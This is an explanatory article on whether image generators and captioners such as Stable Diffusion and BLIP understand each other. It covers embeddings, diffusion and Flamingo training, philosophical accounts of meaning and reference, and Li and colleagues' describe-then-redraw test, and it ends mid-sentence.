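# Do text-to-image and vision-language models share an understanding of images, and how can it be tested?

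## How image generators and image describers work

A text-to-image model, also called a generator, produces an image from a written prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E and the openly available Stable Diffusion are well-known examples. A vision-language model takes an image, often with some text, and answers in text. DeepMind's Flamingo was an influential early example, and BLIP and Qwen3-VL are others. A vision-language model that only describes images is called a captioner. All these models are neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by reducing the network's errors on examples.

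*Do DALL-E and Flamingo Understand Each Other?* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test of mutual understanding between a captioner and an image generator. The captioner describes an image, the generator redraws it from the description, and a close match between the two images counts as evidence that the models understand each other. The strength of that evidence depends on how the experimenters measure closeness and on what each model had to learn to do its task.

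### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

A neural network represents an image or a sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an illustration. For example, a network might give a photograph of a dog the embedding (4, 3), a pencil drawing of the same dog (3, 4), and a photograph of a truck (4, −3). The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors.

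$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

All three lists have length 5, since 4² + 3² = 5². The dog photograph and the dog drawing score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. The dog photograph and the truck photograph score (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28, and the drawing and the truck score 0. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length, so (8, 6) scores 1 against (4, 3).

A high score does not indicate what the two items have in common. In the example, the two dogs are close together, but a network trained differently might have placed the two photographs close together and the drawing far away. Both arrangements would be legitimate, because similarity is always relative to a particular network, and that network's training determines which differences count.

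The network researchers most often use for this purpose is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder output lists of numbers of the same length, so a picture and a sentence can share one space. OpenAI trained it on images from the web and the text that accompanied them. For a batch of 1,000 image-text pairs, CLIP computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives 1,000 similarities for true pairs and 999,000 for mismatches. Training raises the similarities of true pairs and lowers those of mismatches. The loss (the quantity that training minimises) has two terms. One penalises the network for failing to pick out the right text for an image from among the 1,000, and the other for failing to pick out the right image for a text. After enough batches, the sentence "a dog on a beach" lands near photographs of dogs on beaches, including ones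 that were not in the training set.

This contrastive training rewards only those distinctions that help to tell one caption's image from the others in the batch. If two pictures would attract much the same caption on the web, training does little to teach CLIP to separate them, even if they differ in details that matter to some viewers, such as the exact number of chairs. CLIP also cannot write descriptions. *Flamingo* (2022) notes that models of this kind return only a similarity score between a text and an image, which is enough for sorting pictures into categories supplied beforehand.

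Experimenters use CLIP to score how well one picture matches another. The models under test also use parts of CLIP or of its training method. For example, the original Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder.

### How a diffusion model draws

Stable Diffusion and the later versions of DALL-E are diffusion models, which are trained to predict the noise added to pictures.

The procedure takes an image from the training set, together with its caption, and picks a noise level at random. It then blends the image with random static of that strength, anywhere from a light grain to a complete snowstorm. A text encoder turns the caption into embeddings. The generator receives the noisy image, the noise level and the encoded caption, and from these it must estimate the static. The loss is the squared difference between the static that went in and the static that the network predicted:

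$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2,\qquad x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ the static, $t$ the noise level, $x_t$ the blend, $c$ the encoded caption, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of the static. $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at level $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, noise levels and draws of static.

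For example, suppose a pixel's value is 0.5, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, and the static at that spot is 1. The blend is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts 0.9 for the static, the squared error is 0.01. Working backwards from that guess gives (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575 for the clean pixel, slightly brighter than the 0.5 that a perfect guess would give.

To generate an image, the program starts with a prompt and random noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the two steps repeat, typically tens of times, until a picture is left. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt produces a different picture on every run, and any test that feeds a caption to a generator has to account for this variation. Stable Diffusion also reduces computation by running these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands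 into pixels at the end.

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention. In a cross-attention layer, each position in one sequence computes weights over the positions of another and takes in a weighted average of their contents. In the generator, the first sequence is the unfinished image and the second is the encoded prompt, so a patch that is turning into fur can put a large weight on the word "dog".

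The loss has no term for objects, counts or positions. Knowing them lowers the loss only when it helps the network predict the added noise, and the caption helps most when the noise is heavy and little of the picture is visible. Researchers can also compute the same prediction error for an existing picture. They add noise to a photograph, have the network estimate that noise once with the caption "a cat" and once with "a dog", and see which caption gives the smaller error. A generator can therefore serve as a classifier, and researchers can compare its choices with those of a model that answers in words.

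### How Flamingo and BLIP describe

Flamingo is built on a language model, a network that continues a text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it. Alayrac and colleagues wanted to make three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 1.4, 7 and 70 billion weights, respond to pictures without retraining them. They froze each language model, meaning that training could no longer change its weights, and added a connection to it from a second frozen network.

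That second network is the vision encoder. DeepMind first trained it on pairs of images and text with the same two-term contrastive loss as CLIP, then froze it too. It turns each image into a grid of features whose size depends on the size of the image. A small trainable component, the Perceiver Resampler, condenses the grid into 64 visual tokens, which carry all the information the language model receives about the image.

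The other trainable parts are new cross-attention layers, which DeepMind inserted between the existing layers of the language model. They work like the cross-attention layers in a diffusion model, except that each position in the text being generated receives a weighted average of information from the image, instead of the reverse. A gate multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α), where α is an adjustable number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers contribute nothing at first, and Flamingo begins training as an unaltered language model. Training then opens the gates as far as this improves text prediction.

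Flamingo's ability to describe dogs or beaches comes mostly from a network trained only on text. Training with images taught the resampler and the added layers to convert visual features into a form that this network could already use.

DeepMind used only material from the web for that training, with no labels made for the purpose. The material included text and images from about 43 million webpages, 1.8 billion images with their alt-text (the short description that a webpage stores for an image), another 312 million images with longer descriptions, and 27 million short videos with captions. In all cases, the model learned to predict the text, given the pictures that came before it.

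Flamingo can learn a task from examples in its prompt. On COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the largest version's captions scored 84.3 with no example images in the prompt, 103.2 with four and 113.8 with 32, all with the same weights. The score measures how similar the captions are to ones written by people, so part of the gain may come from matching the style of those captions and part from including the details their writers thought worth mentioning. Captions are therefore an uncertain guide to how much of an image a model has recognized.

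BLIP is simpler. In Li and colleagues' summary, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into a sequence of embeddings. A text decoder then writes the caption token by token while attending to those embeddings. BLIP's training updates the encoder and decoder together, whereas Flamingo's keeps a large language model frozen.

### What has become of DALL-E and Flamingo

Li and colleagues named DALL-E and Flamingo in their title, but those models' weights were not public at the time, so they ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion and BLIP. Much of the later research also uses downloadable models, because outsiders cannot test a model's internal activations without downloading it.

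OpenAI has since retired DALL-E. On 25 March 2025, an image generator built into the chat model GPT-4o became the default in ChatGPT, and DALL-E remained optional, according to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). OpenAI closed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 to developers on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The last official way to use DALL-E inside ChatGPT was due to be removed on 30 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). By November 2026, OpenAI was directing developers to gpt-image-2.6-sunburst and gpt-image-2.6-flare.

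The technical report *Gemini* (2023) lists Flamingo among the inspirations for how Google's Gemini models encode images. According to the report, Gemini differs from Flamingo because Google trained it on several media from the start and it can produce images as well as take them in. Users got access to image generation later, when Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with the feature built in in March 2025, as *Gemini 2.5* (2025) recounts. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a system that accepts text, images, audio and video and returns both text and images. According to the card, the system occasionally confuses left and right. A successor based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, Nano Banana 2.1, appeared in October 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's report *Google, görsel üretimde yeni bir çerçeve sunan "Nano Banana 2.1" modelini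 duyurdu* (2026).

Many leading systems, then, now both read images and draw them. A unified model is one model that its makers have trained both to describe images and to generate them. The label covers quite different constructions, which *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts into three types:

| Type | How it draws | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Converts images into tokens and predicts them one after another, as it does with words | Chameleon, Emu3, Janus |
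| Deep fusion | A single network processes text and images, but produces the image by diffusion | Transfusion, BAGEL |
| Shallow fusion | A vision-language model passes its internal states through a small adapter to a diffusion model | OmniGen2, Qwen-Image |

When OpenAI switched from DALL-E to GPT-4o for image generation, it moved from a diffusion model to an autoregressive method (OpenAI, 2025). Shallow fusion comes close to connecting two separate models, and even more closely integrated designs often use two image encoders. *What Generation Knows* (2026) observes that many unified models use a CLIP-like encoder to read images and a different one, better at preserving detail, to generate them, and that gaps between the two abilities persist. Combining both abilities in one system does not by itself establish whether they draw on the same knowledge.

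### Opposite directions, overlapping data

A generator learns which images are likely given a caption, p(image | caption), and a captioner learns which captions are likely given an image, p(caption | image). Bayes' rule relates the two, because both follow from how often each image and caption occur together. If a generator and a captioner each fit the same pool of pairs well, each will roughly reverse the other, even if the two models have never been connected.

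The training data for image generators and image describers overlap, at least in kind. Li and colleagues point out that generators learn from web collections such as LAION, and Flamingo's billions of examples also came from the web. It is hard for outsiders to tell how many individual pictures DeepMind's private collections share with LAION. But people who write alt-text follow the same habits across the web. They name the main object, leave out background details such as wallpaper, and seldom record spatial relations, such as a cup being to the left of a plate. Models that learn to write such captions and models that learn to draw from them therefore learn the same conventions.

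Some matching behaviour is therefore expected, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose web captions regularly label pictures of crane flies as mosquitoes. A captioner shown a crane fly on a wall would write "a mosquito on a wall", and a generator given those words would draw a crane fly on a wall. The generated picture would closely resemble the original, even though both models had misidentified the insect.

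## What it would mean for two models to understand each other

Suppose a captioner and an image generator both mistake crane flies for mosquitoes. The captioner labels a photo of a crane fly "a mosquito", and the generator, given that caption, draws a crane fly. The pair has passed on the picture correctly but misnamed what is in it. Whether the two models "understand each other" depends on what the phrase means, and it can refer to at least six different claims.

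### Six claims

In the table, C is the captioner, G is the generator and x is an image, so G(C(x)) is the image the generator produces from the captioner's description of x. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as depth, from a model's internal activations.

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| Recovery | A chosen question, such as which animal the picture shows, has the same answer for x and for G(C(x)). |
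| Agreement | Given the same images and the same list of possible answers, both models pick the same answer more often than their separate accuracies would lead one to expect. |
| Shared information | For a chosen property, a probe on one model's activations predicts the property in new images, and so does another probe on the other model's activations. |
| Representational alignment | Both models place the same items at similar relative distances: if one model has a cat closer to a fox than to a truck, so does the other. |
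| Interchangeability | A simple, fixed translation turns an internal state of one model into a state of the other, which then produces the output that its own state would have produced. |
| Shared reference | Matching states in the two models stand for the same thing in the world, and both models apply them to that thing correctly. |

Several of these conditions leave a choice to the experimenter. For recovery, the experimenter must choose which question to test, because a redrawn kitchen may keep the number of chairs but lose the colour of the walls. Li and colleagues instead measure how similar the whole images are, so the network that computes the similarity determines which details count. Agreement must be compared with a baseline, because two models will often agree if both are usually right. If each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent,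 they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. Interchangeability requires a limit on the translator's complexity, because a complicated enough translator could recognise the cat by itself and make the other model draw one.

Shared reference includes a standard of correctness, because a state that could never be wrong would hardly count as representing anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation among its conditions for representation.

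### Which claims imply which

Recovery and agreement can each occur without the other. Suppose a captioner describes a fox as "a small orange animal with pointed ears and a thick tail", and the generator draws a fox from those words. If both must then choose between "fox" and "cat", the captioner may answer "cat" while the generator's prediction error is lower for "fox". Two models can also sort every photograph identically into cats and dogs, but a generator given only the word "cat" has no information about the sofa the cat was lying on.

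Agreement beyond chance implies some shared information, since each model computes its answers from its activations. But the information may not concern the property that the answer names. If two models output "cow" whenever an animal stands on grass, they will agree on most farm photographs, but the information they share is about grass. Artificial agents can even learn to communicate successfully about images of pure noise. Conversely, a model may contain information that it does not use. A probe might recover from a captioner's activations which of two cups is nearer, even though the captioner always names the larger cup as the nearer one and so disagrees with a generator that gets depth right.

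Two models can also hold the same information but arrange it differently. Suppose both record colour (red is 0, blue is 1) and shape (cube is 0, ball is 1), but one multiplies colour by 10 and the other multiplies shape by 10. In (colour, shape) coordinates, the colour-heavy model places a red cube at (0, 0), a red ball at (0, 1) and a blue cube at (10, 0), so the red cube's nearest neighbour is the red ball. The shape-heavy model places them at (0, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 0), so the nearest neighbour is the blue cube. Probes would read both properties from either model without error. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) discusses a similar case in embeddings of sentences such as "I saw a pattern" and "I imagined a pattern". A similarity test can miss the difference between seeing and imagining even when a probe can find it, because other differences in wording affect the similarity score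 more.

Perfect alignment would imply shared information. If all the distances match exactly, one arrangement is a shifted, rotated or mirrored copy of the other, and any linear probe that works on one has an equivalent for the other. Real alignment scores are averages and fall well short of perfect, so one model can lack a fine distinction, such as seven chairs versus eight, with hardly any effect on the score. Two models can also align perfectly when neither has any information about depth.

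Two models can be interchangeable without being aligned. Dividing the colour-heavy model's first coordinate by 10 and multiplying its second by 10 gives exactly the shape-heavy model's state, although objects have different neighbours in the two models. Aligned models may also fail to be interchangeable, because the structure they share may have no effect on anything. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The neurons in a person's brain might differ slightly in hue, and the differences might happen to mirror some relation among nearby objects, but nothing in the brain responds to the hue. A layer of one network could likewise mirror a layer of another through structure that nothing in the network responds to, and transplanting its states would then achieve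 nothing.

Two models can have shared reference without being interchangeable. A street map and a list of directions can describe the same route correctly, yet no simple conversion turns one into the other. Interchangeability doesn't guarantee shared reference either, because two models' states can fit each other without fitting the world, or at least the world as other speakers describe it.

### A pair that swaps "cat" and "dog"

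Suppose a programmer swaps the words "cat" and "dog" in every caption of a large set of captioned photographs, then trains a captioner and a generator from scratch on the result. The swap makes neither task harder, so both models learn as well as they would have from the original captions. Given a photograph of a cat on a mat, the captioner writes "a dog on a mat". Given that caption, the generator draws a cat on a mat, because it learned from the same altered captions.

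| Captioner | Generator | Caption for a cat | Redrawn animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | "cat" | Cat |
| Swapped | Swapped | "dog" | Cat |
| Ordinary | Swapped | "cat" | Dog |
| Swapped | Ordinary | "dog" | Dog |

The swapped pair satisfies recovery as well as an ordinary pair, although an English speaker would find every caption of a cat or a dog wrong. It also satisfies agreement, since both models attach "dog" to photographs of cats, but whether they agree more than their accuracies predict depends on the number of possible answers. By English standards, both models have zero accuracy on these photographs. If "cat" and "dog" are the only possible answers, two models that are always wrong must always agree, so perfect agreement is no more than their accuracies predict. With ten animals to choose from, independent models that spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong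 answers would agree on only one image in nine, so the pair's perfect agreement would be far higher than their accuracies predict.

Probes succeed on both models because the activations still differ between cats and dogs. The probes do not reveal the swap, because the experimenter supplies their training labels, so a probe will output "cat" for a cat whatever word the captioner then writes. Despite the swap, the two models' arrangements of images also align about as well as in an ordinary pair, and their states are about as interchangeable. If a translation can turn the captioner's state for a cat into an ordinary generator's, a similar translation should make the swapped generator draw a cat.

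The pair does not share reference if the claim is about captions read as English, but it may well do so if the claim is about internal states. Cats cause the relevant state in the captioner, and the matching state in the generator leads to pictures of cats.

Any check that brings in ordinary English exposes the swap. A person can read a caption next to its photograph, or ask the generator for a cat and get a dog. An experimenter can replace one of the two models with an ordinary one, as in the last two rows of the table. Using CLIP to compare the photograph with the caption would also reveal the swap, because CLIP learned from ordinary web text. But comparing the original photograph with the redrawn one would give a high score despite the swap.

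### Codes and conventions

The swapped code works because both sides use it. David Lewis gave a similar account of how words get their meanings in *Convention* (1969), which treats language use as a coordination problem, where each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. If a telephone call drops, it matters little who calls back, as long as one person calls and the other waits. Similarly, it matters fairly little which language people speak, as long as their neighbours speak it too. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem and that people follow because they expect others to.

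Lewis's best-known example is the lantern code of the American Revolution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. A sexton sees whether British troops are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs zero, one or two lanterns in a church tower. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns and acts on them. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, describe this sender-receiver model as a sender's rule that maps states to signs, followed by a receiver's rule that maps signs to acts. The payoff depends on how the two rules combine, so a reversed lantern code would have worked just as well if both men had used it.

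A captioner followed by a generator has the same structure, and a successful round trip is weak evidence of which code they use. For n animals and n words, there are n! ways to assign a different word to each animal, and each has a drawing rule that reverses it. With ten animals, only one of the 3,628,800 possible codes is English, but all of them pass a reconstruction test perfectly.

Lewis later proposed that a population uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in it, meaning that speakers try to say only what is true in that language and hearers believe them. If it made sense to say that models try and believe, the swapped pair would count as truthful in a private language where "dog" applies to cats. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe later versions of the sender-receiver model that need no such psychology, because natural selection or reinforcement learning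 shapes the sender's and receiver's rules to fit each other. These versions still don't describe a captioner and a generator trained separately, since neither learned from the other's successes. They coordinate because both learned from captions written by people, who already had a convention.

Donald Davidson, another philosopher of language, thought communication was possible in principle without shared conventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his model case was interpreting a completely unfamiliar language by looking for meanings that make most of the speaker's beliefs true. Someone who applied this method to the swapped captioner would soon decide that its "dog" means cat, and then find its captions accurate.

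That works because cats and dogs look different. W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), argued that translations can differ even when nothing observable distinguishes them. His field linguist hears the word "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. As *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recounts, the linguist will translate it as "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit part", on the working assumption that a short word probably names a whole object that moves against its background. But wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and Quine held that no objective fact settles the choice. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* points out that rival translation manuals each work on their own but generally can't be used in alternation. Mixing ordinary and swapped models fails in a similar way, although, unlike in Quine's case, a single labelled photograph reveals the difference.

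### Words without a world

Other philosophical arguments concern systems that learn from words alone. In 1990, Stevan Harnad called the difficulty of learning meaning this way the symbol grounding problem. In his example, as summarised by Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU*, a person who knows no Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because the definitions lead only to more Chinese words.

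Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions and the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke. For them, understanding an expression e means recovering the intent i. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can make small talk, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply only with a compliment because it has never seen a coconut or a rope. It also cannot help when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone, that is, from any amount of text without a connection to what the text is about.

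The bear example wrongly predicted what AI systems would be unable to do. When Bender and Koller tried the question on GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas current chat models give sensible advice. But many of those models are also trained on images and human ratings, so their success does not refute a claim about text alone.

The argument largely does not apply to captioners and generators. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping if nothing in its training data connected the words to the pictures. Captioned images supply that connection, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from such data to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Flamingo is a mixed case because its language model, like the octopus, had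 learned only from text before DeepMind connected it to pictures.

Some philosophers think even a text-only model's vectors might refer to things. One suggestion is that the vectors correlate with words and the words with objects. Williams sees a serious problem with this, because people so often talk about absent, past or fictional things. The problem is smaller for captions, since the object is usually in the picture. Another suggestion, which Williams attributes to Søgaard, appeals to similarities between the structure of the vectors and the structure of the things. For example, Abdou and colleagues found a modest but statistically significant match between how language models arrange colour words and how the colours are arranged in a standard colour space.

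Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière before him, thinks a match of this kind is not enough to give the vectors real-world content. The ways people use colour words also mirror the colours, so the model might be tracking only the words. The model must also exploit the match, meaning that later processing must respond to the structure, and success at the task must depend on how well the structure fits the colours. Merullo and colleagues have some evidence that models respond to such relations. They extracted a vector from a case where a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding it in other contexts often turned a country into its capital, such as "China" into "Beijing", but had no effect in 37% of cases.

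### What a state is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related argument against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that models converge as they improve because they are all approximating the same reality. They argue that alignment cannot establish what the aligned states represent, using what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers a state that dogs usually trigger. The correlations are the same whether the state represents dogs and is mistaken in this case, or represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is correct.

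The crane fly raises the same problem. If a captioner's "mosquito" state also responds to crane flies, it might represent only mosquitoes and be wrong about crane flies, or it might represent both insects and be right. Finding a matching state in a generator does not settle the question, because that state is ambiguous in the same way. A state could also represent something between the object and the model in the causal chain, such as the photograph. If a model has only received photographs, its "cat" state might represent cats or a certain kind of picture.

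Teleosemantic theories try to solve the problem by saying that a state represents what it has the function of tracking. In animals, evolution determines that function. The usual objection is Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. It has no evolutionary history, so on these theories its thoughts would be about nothing. In Shea's version, functions can also come from learning, so the approach can apply to neural networks. Landau and Keren recommend studying what later parts of a network do with a state and how the state contributes to success or failure at a task.

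Awkwardly, that approach may count a captioner's wrong label as correct if its training captions often made the same mistake. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard yet. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write, which is what its initial training rewarded. A captioner that learned to reproduce web captions is in a similar position. If those captions regularly call crane flies mosquitoes, training rewarded the model for doing the same, and its "mosquito" state arguably represents whatever people caption that way. By the same reasoning, the swapped captioner's "dog" would correctly represent cats. Further training on human ratings can change the standard, because raters can reward true answers over likely ones. Calling a crane fly a mosquito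 then counts as an error, provided that the raters can tell the two apart.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

On a deflationary view, none of this needs settling, because "understanding" is a loose name for a collection of abilities, and once experimenters have measured those abilities there is nothing more to find out. Quine took a similar attitude to meaning. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*, he wrote that where people's dispositions to speak leave a question open, "so much the worse for the terminology of meaning".

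Corona, Alaniz and Akata (2019), in *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games*, use an ability-based definition of this sort. A speaker names an attribute, such as "black wing", and a listener picks which of two images the speaker means. A simulated listener that understands the attribute can use small differences between the images, while one that understands it poorly guesses at random unless the difference is large. Corona and colleagues note that a wrong choice could also come from failing to understand the game or the language, but they assume that neither happens. That distinction would matter for the swapped models. A listener that shared their code would pick the dog every time an English speaker said "cat", even if it could tell the two animals apart perfectly.

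Bender and Koller's story gives the deflationary view some support, since the octopus is finally exposed by a task it cannot do. John Searle's Chinese Room is a harder case for that view. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books, and from outside the answers look like those of someone who understands. Searle held that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and anyone who agrees must hold that no list of abilities is enough for understanding. A deflationist would say that understanding consists of nothing more than those abilities.

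Both sides of that disagreement can accept the results of tests of recovery, agreement, shared information, alignment and interchangeability. Shared reference is harder to reduce to what the two models can do, because whether a captioner can name cats depends on a standard that someone has to choose from outside the pair, such as English usage or photographs with trusted labels.

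## The reconstruction test: describe an image, then redraw it

Li and colleagues say that a captioner and a generator "understand each other if the generated image is similar to the given image". They first posted this criterion in December 2022 and published the work in 2023 at ICCV, a computer vision conference. The test checks how well the generator recovers the original image from its caption, comparing the two images as wholes. They first ran it on BLIP and Stable Diffusion without further training, then trained the two models together.

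### Choosing a caption by redrawing it

For each photograph, BLIP wrote ten captions of 5 to 30 words. To make the captions differ, Li and colleagues had BLIP pick each word at random from the likeliest candidates, using just enough candidates to cover 90% of the probability. Stable Diffusion drew one image from each caption. An image encoder turned the photograph and the ten redrawn images into embeddings, and the caption whose image lay closest to the photograph won:

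$$y^*=\arg\max_{y_i}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(G(y_i))\big),\qquad y_1,\dots,y_{10}\sim C(x)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $C$ is the captioner, $G$ is the generator, and $\phi$ is the image encoder from either CLIP or DINO, a network trained only on images.

This rule doesn't use human captions. Li and colleagues used them afterwards to check whether the winning captions were better than captions picked at random. Their main measure was CIDEr, which compares a caption with several that people wrote for the same image. It counts the words and short phrases they share and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset, so matching "red panda" raises the score far more than matching "standing on". CIDEr scores can exceed 100.

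On NoCaps, a set of 4,500 photographs that includes many kinds of object missing from COCO, captions picked at random scored 74.1 and captions picked by redrawing scored 80.3. On 2,000 COCO photographs, the score rose from 90.1 to 92.0. Most of the NoCaps gain came from photographs of objects that do not occur in COCO, where the score rose by 10.1 points, compared with 2.2 points where all the objects do. BLIP had learned captioning from COCO, so redrawing with Stable Diffusion may have provided a check on BLIP's captions where they were weakest.

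The pool of captions was poor to begin with, though. In an appendix, Li and colleagues vary how randomly BLIP picks its words. When it chose only from candidates covering 10% of the probability, its captions scored 111.8 on NoCaps without redrawing. Random sampling had therefore lowered the score by more than 30 points, and redrawing recovered about six of them. The experiment shows that redrawing can sort good captions from bad ones, but it is a poor way to get a good caption from BLIP.

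Li and colleagues also ran the test from text to image and back. Stable Diffusion generated several images from a person's caption of a photograph, BLIP described each image, and the researchers selected the image whose description was closest to the original caption. On NoCaps, selecting images this way instead of at random reduced their distance from the photograph in CLIP's embedding space from 40.5 to 33.5. It also reduced FID, which measures how much the statistics of a set of generated images differ from those of real ones, from 32.4 to 29.6.

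One example starts from a caption about a woman in black playing the harp on a stage. BLIP described one of the generated images as a woman in a black dress playing a harp, and that image scored 0.68 for similarity to the photograph. It described another as a woman holding a pair of scissors, which scored 0.36. Ranking images by their descriptions can also go wrong. For a caption about a saxophone on a glass table, the image ranked third was the most similar to the photograph, scoring 0.77, while the image ranked first scored 0.61.

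When Li and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with LAFITE, an older and weaker generator, picking captions by redrawing still raised CIDEr on NoCaps, but only to 77.4, as one would expect if the test depends on how well the generator draws. A second result is harder to explain. When they replaced BLIP with BLIP-2 to describe Stable Diffusion's images, the distance to the photograph fell only to 39.4, not as low as with BLIP, although BLIP-2 writes better captions by CIDEr. If a good round trip indicates understanding, this would mean that Stable Diffusion understands images better when paired with the worse captioner.

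### Training the two models together

If better captions give better redrawings, then training a captioner to produce better redrawings might improve its captions. Li and colleagues tested this by training BLIP and Stable Diffusion jointly on the sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{TG}+L_{IR}+L_{IG}+L_{TR}$$

| Loss | What goes in | What raises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation, $L_{TG}$ | A photograph | BLIP's caption departs from the human one |
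| Image reconstruction, $L_{IR}$ | BLIP's caption of a photograph | Stable Diffusion mispredicts the noise added to that photograph |
| Image generation, $L_{IG}$ | A human caption of a photograph | Stable Diffusion mispredicts the noise added to that photograph |
| Text reconstruction, $L_{TR}$ | An image that Stable Diffusion made from a human caption | BLIP's caption departs from the human one |

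$L_{TG}$ and $L_{IG}$ are the models' ordinary training losses. The two reconstruction losses connect the models. Training adjusts each weight according to the loss's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. But a caption made of words blocks this calculation, because BLIP outputs either "cow" or "bull" and can't move slightly from one word towards the other.

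Li and colleagues got around this by averaging word embeddings instead of choosing words. At each position in the caption, BLIP gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and these probabilities are the weights in an average of the word embeddings from Stable Diffusion's text encoder. If BLIP gives "cow" 0.7 and "bull" 0.3, the encoder gets 0.7 times the embedding of "cow" plus 0.3 times that of "bull", and a small change in BLIP's weights changes the average slightly. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so a fixed table converts one model's tokens into the other's. More than 60% of the COCO captions came out as the same tokens in both.

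A finished redrawing would take dozens of steps, so the loop instead adds noise to the original photograph and has Stable Diffusion predict that noise, with BLIP's blended caption as the prompt. A caption that fits the photograph should make the noise easier to predict. In the opposite direction, a single noise prediction gives a rough estimate of the clean image, and BLIP describes that estimate.

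The gains were small. After training on 113,000 COCO images with five captions each, the base version of BLIP improved from 109.7 to 111.8 on NoCaps and from 133.3 to 134.6 on COCO. BLIP-2 improved from 119.9 to 121.0 on NoCaps. Stable Diffusion's results were mixed. Its images for NoCaps captions moved slightly closer to the photographs (from 40.4 to 39.8 in CLIP distance), but FID worsened from 21.2 to 22.0. On COCO, ordinary fine-tuning on human captions brought the images closer to the photographs than joint training did.

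Li and colleagues also trained BLIP with parts of the scheme removed:

| What BLIP learned from | CIDEr on NoCaps |
|---|---|
| Human captions of photographs (the starting point) | 109.7 |
| Human captions paired with Stable Diffusion's images | 110.2 |
| Human captions of photographs, plus image reconstruction | 110.9 |
| All four losses | 111.8 |
| Image reconstruction alone | 102.3 |

Some of the gain evidently comes from having extra training pictures, which any decent generator could supply. In the last row, BLIP's score fell 7.4 points from 109.7 when it was trained only to help Stable Diffusion reconstruct photographs. Li and colleagues say that human captions keep the model from overfitting the reconstruction objective. Without them, BLIP can learn to write captions that help the generator but are less like those people write.

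Bayes' rule suggests why. Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, treat the reconstruction score of a caption $y$ for an image $x$ as an estimate of $\log p(x\mid y)$, the log-probability that the generator would produce $x$ from $y$. Since

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

and $p(x)$ is the same for every caption of a given photograph, the best caption is the one with the highest $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$. Suppose people would write "a dog on a beach" for 20% of the copies of some photograph and for 1% of all photographs, which gives a ratio of 20. Suppose they would write "a wet spaniel shaking itself at low tide" for 2% of the copies and 0.01% of all photographs, which gives 200. Reconstruction then scores the spaniel caption ten times higher, although people would write it a tenth as often. Adding $\log p(y\mid x)$, the score for the reverse direction,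 corrects for this. As Bahng and colleagues show, the sum of the two scores is

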